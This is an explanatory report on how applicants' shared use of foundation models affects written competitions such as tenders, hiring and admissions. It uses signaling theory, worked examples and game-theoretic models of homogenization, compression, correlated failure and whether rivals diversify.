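# Competitive selection when every candidate is written with the same AI model

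## How written competitions pick winners, and what a shared model changes

In a written competition, people or firms submit texts, and a reader picks one or a few winners based on them. Employers use such competitions to hire, universities to admit students, and research funders and government buyers to award money. Many entrants now draft their texts with a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies make the popular models, so rivals for the same job or contract often get help from the same source. Arvind Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists fifty kinds of message or document that people can now produce with almost no effort using AI. Many are competition entries, such as grant proposals, scholarship essays, replies to government tenders,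 freelancers' pitches and poems for literary prizes.

In this report, a candidate is an entry, such as a bid, essay or cover letter, and an applicant is the person or firm that submits it. Evaluators read candidates mostly to judge the applicants.

### Ten bids for one cleaning contract

Suppose a town council wants a firm to clean its forty schools for three years. It publishes a description of the work, and ten firms send written bids. Each bid contains a price, yes-or-no answers on matters such as whether the firm accepts the contract terms, and several pages of prose answering open questions, such as how the firm will cover for sick cleaners. The UK government's *Bid Evaluation Guidance Note* (2021) recommends that at least two evaluators score the bids separately and that a moderator then help them agree on a single score. The council announces in advance how much weight price and quality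 will get. If it cares far more about the service than the price, it might choose 80/20 in favour of quality, one of the note's examples.

The council wants to know how each firm will behave once it has the contract, including whether it will keep its staff and whether a supervisor will turn up when a school rings at seven in the morning. It will find out only during the first winter, after it has signed. Evaluators may not rely on what they remember about a firm, so they have to judge the written bid. Britain's Government Commercial Agency, in *How to evaluate bids* (2022), tells moderators to watch for comments that suggest an evaluator considered matters outside the bid, such as past experience, because these may point to an unfair process. On the agency's sample scale, a bid gets 0 if it contains no evidence of the necessary expertise and 1 if the evidence is weak or incomplete.

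A written answer can still be a fair guide to a firm's experience. A firm that has cleaned schools for ten years has dealt with a flu outbreak in February, so its manager can write a detailed answer on sick cover in an afternoon. A firm that has only cleaned offices could write an equally good answer, but someone there would have to call staffing agencies, work out travel times between schools and think through problems that nobody at the firm has faced. Most such firms will not do this work, or will do it badly, so evaluators infer experience from a good answer.

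### Why a costly text is informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence described the general version of this inference for employers, who also have to choose before they know how good an applicant is. He divided the traits an employer can see into indices, which the applicant can't change, such as age, and signals, which the applicant can change at some cost, such as education. He argued that a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. Otherwise all applicants make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

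In his worked example, weak workers produce 1 for the employer and strong workers produce 2. Each unit of schooling costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker one half, and schooling doesn't raise anyone's output. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling is strong, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A weak worker who bought 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the wage of 1 without schooling. A strong worker who buys them is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only strong workers therefore go to school, which confirms the employer's belief. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same result.

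If schooling costs both groups the same, any threshold worth meeting for one group is worth meeting for the other, and employers can no longer use schooling to tell them apart. Spence showed that all workers can still go on paying for the credential if employers assume that anyone without it is less productive, because each worker would lose by being the only one to stop.

Spence counted time as a cost, so the hours spent on a good bid or letter can serve as a signal in the way schooling does. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) treats job applications and college essays as signals of this kind, which large language models have made much easier to produce. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, writes in Knowledge at Wharton that a well-written cover letter used to suggest a strong applicant. Tailoring it to the job suggested that the applicant really wanted that job, since few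 people would otherwise spend hours on it. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce a well-written, tailored letter in minutes.

Written bids were never a perfect signal of how well a firm would do the work. Spence noted that a trait can work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, because whatever makes it easy to acquire may have little to do with the skill a given employer needs. A cleaning firm, for example, can write well but clean badly. Firms could also hire professional bid writers long before ChatGPT. The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a policy note for public buyers, treats AI much like that kind of help. Suppliers may use it, and buyers may ask whether they did but should not score the answer. AI is far cheaper than a bid writer, though, and any firm can get it.

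Making applications easier to write doesn't necessarily make them less informative. If an AI model cut everyone's costs to a tenth in Spence's example, schooling would still cost strong applicants half as much as weak ones, and an employer could sort them by requiring ten times as much of it. People who judge written work often cannot raise their requirements this way, because they set page limits and use scoring scales with a maximum. A model also might not help all applicants equally. If it saves weak applicants much more effort than strong ones, the difference in effort that made the text informative disappears, and economists have built formal models of when this happens.

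### Alike, indistinguishable, or wrong together

People who worry about AI-written entries tend to treat three different problems as one. Homogenization means that entries become more alike in wording, structure or ideas. Compression means that the gap in apparent quality between strong and weak applicants shrinks, whether or not their texts resemble each other. Correlated failure means that several entries contain the same mistake because they have a common source, so the chosen ones fail together. The council's tender could suffer from any one of these without the others.

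Bids can be alike and still easy to rank. Suppose all ten firms paste the council's questions into the same chatbot, and their answers on sick cover have the same headings, the same three-step plan and much of the same phrasing. The procurement lawyer Anja Beriro, in *AI and procurement*, thinks something like this could well happen, because bidders who work from the same tender documents may give their tools much the same input. But each firm still has to add its own facts. If one has sixty trained cleaners within five miles of the schools and another has four, evaluators would easily tell them apart, and the shared layout might even help, as a standard form does.

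Similarity does more harm when the text itself is the product. If the council runs a slogan contest and receives ten versions of one slogan, it has nothing to choose between. This reduces the selection gain, which is how much better the chosen entry is than the average entry. If an expert would rate ten slogans at 45, 50, 55 and so on up to 90, their average is 67.5 and the best one beats it by 22.5 points. Ten near-copies rated 75 each have a higher average, but the selection gain is zero and the winner is worse.

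If each of the ten firms hired a different and equally gifted ghostwriter, the council would get compression without likeness. No two bids would share a paragraph, but all would be excellent, including those from firms that have never cleaned a school. Suppose Firm A is good and expensive, and Firm B is poor and cheap. When they write their own bids, A scores 90 for quality and 60 for price, while B scores 60 for quality and 90 for price. Under the 80/20 rule, A wins by 84 to 66. If ghostwriters bring both firms to 85 for quality, B wins by 86 to 80. The UK government warns buyers that if badly designed criteria tend to give most bidders the same quality score, price may decide the contract even though quality has the higher weight. A coarse scoring scale can have the same effect. If evaluators can choose from only four marks, most bids may get the same one or two, even when a careful reader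 could have ranked the bids.

A shared model can make the winners fail together even when the bids read differently and the evaluators rank them correctly. Suppose every firm has taken the same fact from the model without checking it, say an out-of-date figure for the minimum wage. The council splits the forty schools into four lots and picks the four best firms, so that one bankruptcy cannot leave every school dirty. If each firm's plan had its own independent one-in-ten chance of a ruinous error, all four would fail together once in ten thousand cases. If the one-in-ten error comes from the source they share, all four fail together once in ten. The expected number of failed firms is 0.4 either way, but with a shared error the council loses the protection it hoped to get by picking several. The shared error is also harder to catch. An evaluator has a reason to look up the wage figure if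 one plan in ten gives a different one, but not if all ten agree.

Software that checks bids for similar wording would flag the tender where ranking was easy but pass the ghostwritten bids and the ones with the bad wage figure.

### Applicants who share a model and evaluators who share one

Algorithmic monoculture means many parties relying on the same algorithm or model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, apply the term to evaluators, such as employers or lenders who all screen people with one algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. Applicants bear much of the risk, since an algorithm that rejects someone for an odd reason can shut that person out of the whole market. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a certain good applicant one time in five. All ten will reject her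 about once in ten million cases if they judge independently, but one time in five if they share an algorithm. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this pattern outcome homogenization, the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The term refers to similar verdicts, even if the texts being judged vary widely.

The council's tender is the reverse case, in which many applicants share a model and one evaluator reads what they send. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, points out that sharing a model leads less automatically to the same output here. Employers who run the same scoring algorithm on an applicant get the same score, but people who ask the same chatbot for help will type different things and could in principle get completely different answers.

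Raghavan uses the party game Scattergories as an example. Players must name, for instance, a fish that begins with S, and they score only if nobody else gave the same answer. Alice notices that Bob is using ChatGPT under the table. If she uses it too, she may get the same fish, so she opens a different chatbot. Raghavan hypothesizes that this is a good choice because, when the aim is fixed, switching tools changes the answer more than rewording the request does. One reason to expect this is that developers try to make their tools respond similarly to requests that differ in wording but not in meaning. Rival bidders have nearly the same aim because they are all answering the same questions for the same buyer.

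Both kinds of sharing can occur in one competition, for example, when an employer screens cover letters with the same model the applicants used to write them.

### How much two models have in common

Two bidders who "use the same AI" may be using the identical system, older and newer versions from one company, or rival systems trained on much of the same text. Bommasani's definition of monoculture includes systems that only share components, and the paper's component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more homogeneous outcomes. If something similar holds for writing, Alice's switch will help her less than she hopes, because her new chatbot learned about fish from many of the same pages. Raghavan puts more weight on the differences between tools. Companies train them on somewhat different data, so they should disagree at least some of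 the time, especially on questions with no single right answer.

If four of the council's bidders use ChatGPT, three use Claude and three use Gemini, the council may be reading bids from three sources or from something closer to one, and only measurement can settle which. Brand names can also hide a shared model, since ten firms that subscribe to ten different bid-writing products may all be using the same foundation model.

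### Which evidence bears on which question

Theorists use formal models to work out when AI help hides who is better, and whether rivals would keep using the same tool once they see that being alike hurts them. The answers depend on the costs and rewards the theorists assume, and do not show how large any effect is in a real market. Researchers can establish homogenization by comparing texts that people wrote with and without AI, but this does not settle whether compression occurs, as the cleaning bids showed.

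Studying compression requires evaluators' judgements of applicants. In an experiment, researchers can also measure each applicant's ability separately and calculate screening accuracy, which is how closely the judgements match that ability, but the setting is artificial. Records from hiring platforms, funders and universities come from real decisions with real money at stake, but they usually lack a measure of true ability, and a change in who wins can have causes other than AI. Studying correlated failure requires the answers of several models, or the verdicts of several evaluators, on the same cases, so that researchers can count how often they are wrong together and compare that with the number expected by chance. Trials of new rules, such as live interviews or limits on the number of entries, can test whether evaluators can recover the lost information and how much it costs them.

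## Theory of when AI help hides who is better

In the council's slogan contest, ten widely spaced slogans gave a selection gain of 22.5 points and ten near-copies gave none. Most real pools fall somewhere in between, and a short formula covers them. Assume that quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and that the qualities of any two entries have correlation c. At c = 0, knowing how good one entry is gives no clue about the others. At c = 1, all the entries are equally good. The best of n entries then beats the average entry, in expectation, by

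σ × √(1 − c) × m

where m depends only on the number of entries. It is the expected value of the highest of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mathematical note *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral behind it, which for the highest draw is

m = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. Any of the n entries can come top, and an entry with value x comes top only if the other n − 1 all fall below x. The average top value is 0.56 for two entries, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

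The factor √(1 − c) appears because each entry's quality has a part that the whole pool shares and a part of its own. Every entry has the same shared part, so a buyer can gain by choosing well only from the entries' own parts, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − c). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed in general how to get results for equally correlated entries from those for independent ones.

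The gain is 1.54σ with ten unrelated entries but only 0.77σ with ten entries correlated at 0.75, which is less than three unrelated entries would give. Inviting more people barely helps, since matching three unrelated entries takes about fourteen at that correlation.

A buyer may still gain from AI, because it can raise the quality of all the entries. Suppose slogans average 60 points with a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten unrelated slogans would average about 83. If a shared chatbot raises the correlation between the slogans' scores to 0.75 and changes nothing else, the best would average 71.5. The chatbot has to raise the average slogan by more than 11.5 points, or 0.77 standard deviations, before the buyer gains. If it raises the average to 80, the winner averages 91.5. The buyer also takes on more risk, because a chatbot that has a poor idea for the brief spoils all ten slogans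 at once. The standard deviation of the winner's quality rises from about 9 points to about 14.

All this assumes that the buyer can spot the best entry. Evaluators' marks contain errors, which multiply the gain by the correlation between marks and true quality within the pool. If the errors vary as much as quality does in a pool of unrelated entries, that correlation is 0.71 and the gain falls from 1.54σ to 1.09σ. In the pool correlated at 0.75, the true differences are half as large but the errors are as large as before, so the correlation between marks and quality falls to 0.45 and the gain drops from 0.77σ to 0.34σ. Evaluators' errors remove about 30% of the gain in the varied pool and 55% in the similar one.

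### Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright's model

A buyer choosing a slogan gets the slogan itself, whereas a buyer running a tender for cleaning schools gets the firm that wrote the winning bid. Writing bids with the same chatbot doesn't make firms equally good at cleaning, so their abilities vary as much as before. The gain from picking the firm the evaluator rates highest is r × σ × m, where σ is now the standard deviation of ability and r is the correlation between ability and the evaluator's judgement. The effect of AI on this gain therefore depends on how it changes r.

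Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, built an economic model to answer this. An applicant writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan. An evaluator estimates the applicant's expertise from it and pays the applicant a fixed share of that estimate. The quality of the pitch is a sum:

pitch = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is how much AI improves this applicant's pitch, and it is zero if AI isn't available. Noise is luck and anything else unrelated to expertise. Applicants know their own expertise and boost. The evaluator sees only the total, but knows whether AI is available and how expertise and boosts vary across the population.

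Effort doesn't affect the comparison between applicants. An extra unit of effort raises the evaluator's estimate by the same amount for every applicant and is equally burdensome for each, so they all work equally hard. The evaluator can calculate that level of effort and subtract it. Strong applicants stand out because their expertise shows directly in the text, whereas in Spence's schooling example they stand out by getting more schooling.

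The evaluator can't separate expertise, boost and noise in a pitch. The best estimate of an applicant's expertise starts at the average and moves up or down with the quality of the pitch, by less when pitches are less reliable. The average squared error of this estimate is (1 − r²)σ², where r is the correlation between pitch and expertise. The error is zero when r is 1 and rises to σ² when r is 0, which is the error the evaluator would make by ignoring the pitches and calling everyone average.

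AI affects r in two ways. Boosts vary from one applicant to another, so they blur the pitches. They may also go mainly to strong applicants or mainly to weak ones. Cowgill and colleagues measure the second effect by the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more from AI and negative if they tend to gain less. Write k for this covariance, g for the variance of the boost and v for the variance of the noise. Then

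r² = (σ² + k)² ÷ [σ² × (σ² + 2k + g + v)]

Without AI, k and g are zero, so r² is σ² ÷ (σ² + v). Comparing the two expressions gives the paper's main result, Proposition 1. AI makes evaluators more accurate if and only if k lies outside a certain interval around zero, and less accurate if k lies inside it. The upper end of the interval is

σ² ÷ (σ² + v) × (√(v² + g(σ² + v)) − v)

This is always above zero, so experts must gain enough more from AI than non-experts do to make up for the blur.

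Below the lower end, AI helps weak applicants so much that they write the best pitches, and an evaluator who knew this could find the strongest applicant by choosing the worst pitch. Cowgill and colleagues think this is less likely in practice. Their formulas imply that it could happen only if the standard deviation of boosts were more than twice that of expertise, so for most purposes only the upper end matters.

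### A worked example

The table assumes that expertise has a variance of 1 and that boost and noise each have a variance of 0.5. "Gap" is how much better, on average, an applicant writes than someone with one unit less expertise. "Scatter" is the variance of pitches among applicants with the same expertise. The last column combines the model with the best-of-ten formula.

| Case | Gap | Scatter | Average error | Gain from picking the best of ten |
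|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| AI, covariance −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| AI, covariance +0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| AI, covariance +0.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

At a covariance of zero, AI favours neither strong nor weak applicants, but the error still rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Strong applicants write better pitches than weak ones by the same margin as before, but the evaluator can't tell whether a good pitch comes from expertise or from a large boost. At −0.2, the margin also shrinks. At +0.33, the error is the same as before AI, and at +0.5 it is lower. The lower end of the interval is −1, but the covariance can't go below −0.71 with these variances, so any negative covariance makes the evaluator less accurate.

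At −0.2, the error almost doubles, but the gain from picking the best of ten falls by less than a quarter. An employer who only wants one good person from a large pool therefore loses less than one who must assess each applicant correctly.

In this example, neither how much pitches vary nor how much evaluators trust them is a reliable sign of lost accuracy. At a covariance of −0.2, the total variance of pitches is 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 without AI, yet evaluators judge much worse. Cowgill and colleagues show that AI bunches pitches together only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost, which here is −0.25. A pitch that is one unit better should raise the evaluator's estimate by 0.67 without AI and by 0.5 with AI in every row of the table, including the row where AI helps the evaluator.

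If AI improves every pitch by exactly the same amount, the evaluator expects the improvement and subtracts it, so r and each applicant's chances stay the same. At the other extreme, AI replaces whatever the applicant would have contributed. The boost is then largest for those who know least and exactly cancels the differences in expertise, so only noise distinguishes one pitch from another. The error rises to σ², and the evaluator can do no better than choosing at random.

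Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with this model, described in a later section, found a slightly negative covariance overall. On Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, in an episode named after the paper, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill said one possible reason is that many tests have a maximum score that too many people are already close to, so AI can do little for the best of them. The paper also describes an example of the opposite case, an informal demonstration by the science presenter Cleo Abram. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. Both improved, but the artist improved more, partly because she could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history. Fradkin suggested take-home data analyses as another example, since they leave a lot of room at the top for someone who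 knows the subject.

### Assumptions that could change the result

The model uses normal distributions, which have no upper limit, so a strong applicant can always write a better pitch. An equal boost is harmless only if the scale has room for it. Suppose three applicants would score 60, 85 and 95 out of 100 on their own, and AI adds 20 points to each, up to the maximum of 100. They now score 80, 100 and 100, and the evaluator can't separate the best two. Cowgill and colleagues chose normal distributions to keep the mathematics manageable. They also tried a version in which expertise, boost and noise are each either present or absent, and drew more than 100,000 distributions at random. In that version, a higher covariance usually went with smaller errors under AI, but the errors also depend on the rest of the distribution, so the covariance is only a rough guide.

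Cowgill and colleagues also treat boost and noise as unrelated, which leaves out one way AI could help evaluators. Some of the noise in a bid is writing skill that has nothing to do with cleaning schools. If AI mainly repairs bad writing, the largest boosts go to firms that write poorly, whether they are good or bad at cleaning, and the boosts cancel noise. In the worked example, if AI halved every applicant's noise and did nothing else, the error would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, cite some evidence for this effect from Wiles and colleagues, who found that writing software that doesn't generate text made résumés clearer and increased hiring.

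Qian and Yu's own model covers the opposite possibility, that AI widens differences in polishing skill. The employer in their model sees each applicant's credentials and work history, and also asks for written material that applicants can inflate. People who are good at polishing can inflate it more easily, and among applicants with equal credentials, polishing skill is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu prove that as polishing skill varies more, the value of the written material approaches zero under any hiring rule, and the best rule chooses almost the same people as credentials alone would. Cowgill and colleagues' formula gives a similar result at zero covariance. If the variance of the boost in the worked example rises from 0.5 to 5, the error rises from 0.50 to 0.85, close to the 1.0 of an evaluator who ignores the pitches. The effect of chatbots therefore depends heavily on whether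 they make people more or less equal at polishing. A chatbot that everyone uses equally well brings the market close to the harmless case of equal boosts.

Cowgill and colleagues assume that evaluators know AI is available. An evaluator who doesn't know will put too much weight on each pitch and won't subtract the average boost. In the worked example with zero covariance and an average boost of 1, the error is 0.50 for an informed evaluator and 1.0 for an uninformed one, who would do just as well without reading the pitches. Half of the uninformed evaluator's error comes from overrating everyone, which doesn't matter to someone who only ranks the pool but matters a lot to an employer who hires anyone above a fixed standard. Cowgill and colleagues note that evaluators may also be unsure which applicants used AI. In their model, this is equivalent to boosts that vary more, and it causes the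 same kind of loss.

The assumption that everyone works equally hard rules out strong applicants working harder to stand out, the response Spence emphasised. Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) allows for it. In its model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort, and evaluators can't see who used it. Over some range of quality, a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes by hand. Strong applicants may then have to produce a much better letter to prove themselves. If the effort outweighs the benefit of being recognised, strong and weak applicants may all send the same letter.

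AI help can leave strong applicants worse off even if evaluators still identify them. In Spence's example, workers identified as strong earn an extra wage of 1, and each unit of the signal costs weak workers 1 and strong workers 0.5. Strong workers therefore need to buy just over 1 unit, at a cost of about 0.5. If AI cuts the unit costs to 0.6 and 0.4, weak workers would buy up to 1.67 units to earn the extra wage. Strong workers would then need slightly more than that, at a total cost of about 0.67, even though each unit costs them less. If a page limit caps the signal at 1.5 units, strong workers can't buy enough for the letter to separate them from weak ones.

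Vaccari also treats the size of the boost as a business decision. A company that sells AI writing help can profit from making the help better for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then buy more of it to stay ahead. This suggests that the covariance in Cowgill and colleagues' model could change as companies redesign their products, a possibility Cowgill and colleagues also raise.

### When skill with AI is what the employer wants

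In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the employer values only expertise, not the boost an applicant gets from AI. But many employers now expect their staff to use AI every day. To them, an applicant who can get an excellent pitch out of a chatbot may be showing a valuable skill.

The model can account for this objection. Suppose the employer wants expertise plus whatever fraction of the AI boost carries over from writing the pitch to doing the job. In the worked example with zero covariance, an AI-assisted pitch is a better guide than an unassisted one if that fraction is above about 0.31. With a covariance of −0.2, the fraction has to be above about 0.46. The objection therefore holds in both cases if half of the boost carries over.

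It is doubtful that this much carries over to a cover letter. The boost measures improvement, and a poor writer who pastes a job advert into a chatbot improves a lot without showing much skill. Someone who writes well and uses AI expertly may improve less. Also, if everyone in the firm will get much the same results from the same tool, the employer has no reason to choose applicants by how well they do with it. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill defends the assumption by saying that people in real jobs sometimes can't use AI, or don't have to, and need "whatever knowledge is between your ears." The paper concedes that AI may replace part of what workers now need to know, and that employers may then look for other qualities.

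A similar dispute about exams is older. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses people who differ in both their natural performance and their skill at gaming the measure. As gaming gets easier or the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural performance. That is bad for an evaluator who cares only about natural performance, but gaming ability may itself predict something useful. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian students, compared similar students who took the same test either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake, or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthy students preparing for it. Yet the high-stakes scores also predicted university performance better. Preparing for an exam can teach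 a student something that lasts, but it's less clear that a chatbot-written letter teaches the applicant anything.

In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), a recruiter values both an applicant's output, such as published papers, and the applicant's own understanding. Applicants with high potential produce papers whether or not they work deeply, but those with medium potential produce them only by working shallowly with AI. The recruiter sees the papers and the result of a test, which applicants with understanding always pass and others sometimes pass by luck.

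Suppose that half the applicants with papers worked deeply and half relied on AI, and that the test catches 80% of the second group and passes everyone in the first. A recruiter who looks only at papers has a 50% chance of hiring someone who understands the work. If the recruiter hires from those who also pass the test, the chance rises to 83%. The applicants who relied on AI did produce papers, so whether the test is worth running depends on how much the recruiter values understanding in addition to output.

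## Theory of whether rivals keep using the same AI

In the last section's models, applicants have no reason to care which tool their rivals use. They do in a slogan contest, where near-copies are worth little. Raghavan used Scattergories to illustrate this incentive, showing why Alice would avoid Bob's chatbot, and built a game-theoretic model around it. He concluded that AI-driven sameness is unlikely to last in competitive markets, because each producer gains by differing from the others. That conclusion depends on how the competition rewards its entrants, and many written competitions reward them differently.

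### The game

Each player uses an AI tool to produce one output, and each type of output has a value. A player earns the value of their output's type divided by x^γ, where x is the number of players who produced that type and γ (gamma) sets how much duplication reduces the payoff. At γ = 0, duplication doesn't reduce the payoff. At γ = 1, players who produce the same type split its value equally. When γ is infinite, matching outputs earn nothing, as in Scattergories.

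Raghavan treats a tool as a ranking of the types from most to least likely. Players can make the tool's choices more random, for instance by raising its temperature setting. But Raghavan assumes that no prompt or setting can make a lower-ranked type more likely than a higher-ranked one. A player who produces the third-ranked type a quarter of the time must therefore produce the second-ranked type at least as often.

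Under this assumption, the mix of outputs a player can get depends on the tool. Without it, a clever prompt could get any mix from any tool, and it wouldn't matter whether rivals shared one. Suppose there are three types of output, worth 1, 0 and 1, and a tool ranks them in that order. Its users can't produce the valuable third type without producing the worthless second type just as often, so they have a reason to look for a tool with a different ranking.

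Raghavan checked the assumption on six small open models, using eleven prompts at three temperatures each. Some prompts asked for answers that nobody else would think of. The rankings still varied much less between prompts than between models, and a clustering program given only the distances between rankings grouped every setting under the right model. The prompts were short and generic, though. A cleaning firm that pastes in its staff list and travel times gives the chatbot information its rivals can't, and Raghavan accepts that such personal material could produce different answers.

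### Two posters

Suppose Alice and Bob each use the same tool to design one poster to sell at a town festival. Three hundred visitors will buy only a picture of a swan, and two hundred will buy only a picture of the bridge. In hundreds of buyers, the two pictures are worth 3 and 2, the values in Raghavan's example. If Alice and Bob choose the same picture, they split its buyers, so γ = 1.

If both always draw swans, each sells 1.5, and the bridge lovers go home with nothing. The total value served is 3.0. Alice could earn 2 by switching to the bridge, but so could Bob, and if both switch they earn only 1 each. The symmetric equilibrium, in which both follow the same plan and neither gains by departing from it, is therefore a mixture. If Bob draws a swan with probability p, Alice expects

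3 × (1 − p/2) from a swan, and 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2) from a bridge.

These are equal when p = 4/5, and both are then 1.8. The players together serve 3.6.

They would do better if each drew a swan with probability 3/5. Swan buyers would then miss out only if both players drew bridges, which happens 16% of the time, and bridge buyers only if both drew swans, which happens 36% of the time. The total is 3 × 0.84 + 2 × 0.64 = 3.8. But this plan isn't stable. If Bob follows it, Alice earns 2.1 from a swan and 1.6 from a bridge, so she goes back to swans. She counts only her own sales, including those she takes from Bob, which add nothing to the total.

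Raghavan proved that the same pattern holds for any number of players and types. More rivals or harsher penalties for sameness make the equilibrium more diverse. With three poster designers the chance of a swan falls from 0.80 to 0.68, and with very many it approaches 0.60, the swan's share of the buyers. The equilibrium is never more diverse than the best common plan, and is usually less diverse. Raghavan also proved that the "price of anarchy", the largest possible ratio of the value served by the best plan to the value served in an equilibrium, is 2, so selfish players always serve at least half the value they could with perfect coordination. Alice and Bob would serve all 5 buyers if one always drew swans and the other always drew bridges, and in the mixed equilibrium they serve 3.6 on average, or 72%.

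### Scattergories and app icons

To test whether real models behave this way, Raghavan had the six open models play Scattergories on 25 combinations of letter and category, with up to 15 players. Each player chose a temperature, and a seventh model judged whether the answers were valid. He mostly used the gentler rule that players with the same answer share the point. The equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players and, where an equilibrium existed, was no higher than the temperature that would have been best for everyone.

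The better model depended on the number of rivals, so testing each model alone would have led to the wrong choice for a crowded competition. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better, and a clear majority of players picked it when they could use either model. Llama 3.1 usually had one good answer, and much of the variety it gained at higher temperatures came from wrong answers, whereas Phi-3.5 could give many different right ones.

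The other test used four text-to-image models to design app icons. A customer has a particular icon in mind but gives the designers only a description, and the designer whose image comes closest wins everything. Each designer chose only which model to use. CogView4 came closest on average, with a distance of 0.413 from the target against 0.462 for the weakest model, PixArt-Sigma, but not every designer used it. As Raghavan increased the number of designers to 20, they spread across more models and their icons looked less alike, though still more alike than would have been best for customers. This test is better evidence about a slogan contest than the word game is, because a client picking one slogan is much like a customer picking one icon.

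### Competitions in which sameness costs nothing

How much players diversify depends on the size of the penalty, γ. The poster example can be solved for any γ, which gives the following chance of a swan.

| γ | What a swan keeps of its value if both players draw one | Chance that each player draws a swan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 67% |
| Infinite | 0% | 60% |

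A small penalty for duplication has no effect. A bridge is worth 2 if nobody else chooses it, so nobody switches from a swan worth 3 until duplication removes more than a third of the swan's value.

Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework. If a problem set works just as well when another school has a similar one, his model predicts that teachers will use similar sets. Once some teachers post their solutions online, students can look up answers to similar sets, so the model predicts that teachers will start to vary them.

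The council's cleaning tender is mostly like the homework before anyone posts solutions. Suppose evaluators mark the answer on sick cover from 0 to 3 against published criteria. The chatbot's standard answer meets every criterion and gets 3, while a more unusual answer gets 2. A firm's mark doesn't fall when another firm writes the same thing, so γ is zero, and every firm should submit the standard answer however many firms bid. Each firm should also use whichever tool writes the most compliant answer, even if all its rivals use it.

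Awarding a single contract does not push firms to write different answers, even though ten firms with equal marks and equal prices each have only a one-in-ten chance. A firm that writes the unusual answer scores 2 against nine rivals on 3 and has no chance. Alice's bridge poster sells because two hundred people want a bridge and will not buy a swan, whereas the council has no separate budget for unusual answers. Rivals diversify only if crowding hurts them and a different entry can still earn something. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a case that meets both conditions. Drug companies that all used the same algorithm to rank compounds would not all chase the top one, because only one firm can patent it and the compounds further down are worth having too.

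Ranking résumés by keyword match fails both conditions. If software scores each résumé by how many terms from the job advert it contains, an applicant's score stays the same when a hundred others use those terms, and describing the same experience in different words lowers it. The model predicts that applicants will converge on the advert's vocabulary, and competition gives them no reason to stop.

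A single prize can still reward being different when nobody knows in advance what the evaluator will like. Suppose the standard answer always gets 3, while an unusual answer gets 5 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise. The unusual answer averages only 1.8, but against nine standard answers it wins one time in five, whereas a tenth standard answer would win one time in ten. The standard answer has the better chance when there are fewer than five bidders, and the unusual one when there are more than five. If the scale stops at 3, however, the unusual answer can at best tie, and copying is better however many firms bid. So a low maximum mark and precise criteria, which cause compression, also remove the reason to be different. Evaluators can change their scoring to reward difference, but this has drawbacks.

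### Being different with the same tool

Even when applicants would gain by differing from their rivals, producing different work may take effort. Raghavan's model assumes that players can produce any mixture the tool's ranking allows without effort. In an earlier model, *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), telling the AI what you want takes time and effort. Users with common tastes accept the default output, users with unusual tastes explain their preferences only partly, and everyone's work moves towards the average. The same effort could discourage players in the poster game from differing. When both players draw swans, Alice can raise her earnings from 1.5 to 2 by switching to a bridge, but she will keep the default if the effort of steering the tool away from it outweighs the gain of 0.5.

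People seem to respond to the incentive. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote stories with AI. Participants with an incentive to be different kept less of the AI's text and wrote markedly more diverse stories. Much of the added diversity came from their own editing after they had finished with the chatbot. Participants who kept little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. This fits Raghavan's prediction that competition encourages diversity, but the writers achieved it by using less of the AI's output, an option his model leaves out.

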